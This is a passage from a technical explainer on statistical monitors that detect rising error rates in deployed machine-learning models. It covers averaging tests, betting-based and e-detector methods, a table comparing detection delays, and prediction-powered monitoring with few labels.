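Because this approach averages over the whole period since deployment, it responds more slowly to a change after a long stable period. Suppose the measured risk is 10 percent, U is 12.5 percent and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so L_t has to exceed 17.5 percent. If the error rate jumps to 30 percent after 1,000 stable predictions, the average takes 600 new examples to reach that level, even with no allowance for noise, and it takes 6,000 if the jump comes after 10,000 stable predictions.

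The method requires losses with a known upper limit, independent examples and labels, which may arrive late.

### Betting against the model

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each step instead of the average so far. Their monitor works like a gambler who bets that the model's risk is above a limit. Suppose the limit is 15 percent and the gambler starts with $1. One possible bet multiplies this wealth by 1.85 after each error and by 0.85 after each correct prediction. At an error rate of exactly 15 percent, the expected multiplier is

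0.15 · 1.85 + 0.85 · 0.85 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain while the error rate stays within the limit. The probability that the wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1/20, and an alarm at that point has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being false. The error probability may depend on earlier examples, so the test also suits a model that keeps learning. Like the previous method, it needs labels and bounded losses.

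A single bet has the same problem with long stable periods. At a 10 percent error rate, the wealth shrinks by about 8 percent per prediction. After 1,000 predictions almost nothing is left, and the gambler has to win it all back before the alarm can sound.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every step and adding up the wealth of all the bets. With L_n as the latest multiplier, the total is

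M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1), with an alarm when M_n ≥ 1/α

Here α controls the false-alarm rate. After n steps the gambler has staked n dollars, so while the risk is within the limit, the expected total is at most n. An alarm requires a total of at least 1/α, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps.

This guarantee is weaker than limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues explain that their method can provide the stricter guarantee if the stakes shrink so that they never add up to more than $1. Later bets then start with very little money, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

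The table shows the downside of each choice when the error rate jumps from 10 to 30 percent. The calculations use the multipliers above and assume that errors occur at a steady rate. In the second row, the bet at step j has a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars.

| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Delay after 1,000 stable predictions | Delay after a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | 5% chance of ever having one | 1,240 | 1.2 million |
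| New bets with shrinking stakes | 5% chance of ever having one | 190 | 390 |
| E-detector with equal stakes | At least a million steps to the first, on average | 150 | 150 |

For a monitor that will run for years, the e-detector's guarantee is usually more practical because its delay doesn't grow with the length of the stable period. ADWIN with δ = 0.002 detects the same jump after about 100 examples, but its false-alarm guarantee is 2,000 times weaker. The e-detector also has an easier task, since it tests against a fixed limit and doesn't have to estimate the old error rate. It is designed not to flag a rise from 10 to 14 percent, which ADWIN would eventually detect after a long enough stable period.

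The guarantees also depend on what happens after an alarm. Oda uses betting in a version of the two-axis monitor and points out that its false-alarm limit starts afresh after each reset, so a monitor with a 5 percent limit per segment can raise many false alarms over its lifetime. To keep the lifetime risk at 5 percent, the limit can shrink with the square of the segment's number, to about 3 percent for the first segment, 0.8 percent for the second and so on. Each restart makes the monitor a little slower to raise an alarm. Timans and colleagues describe a similar gap when a monitor tests many settings of a model at once. Its false-alarm limit holds for each setting over time but doesn't cover a user who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best.

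### Guarantees with fewer labels

All these monitors need true labels, but they don't need one for every prediction. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to a stream with few labels. A second model guesses the missing ones. In its simplest form, the risk estimate is

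(average loss on the guessed labels) + (average of true loss − guessed loss on the labelled examples)

The second term corrects the bias from wrong guesses, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is poor. Better guesses reduce the noise in the estimate, so the alarm comes sooner. The labelled examples have to be representative, so a lender that learns the outcomes only of the loans it approved can't use this method.

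In the experiments, each time step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples. On photographs with gradually increasing noise, the average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled examples. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. In a question-answering task, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only labelled examples did so at about step 530.

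The unlabelled data therefore saved only 30 to 40 steps. The delays were still long, even though the monitors allowed up to a 25 percent chance of a false alarm. A better second model helped more. In the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest.
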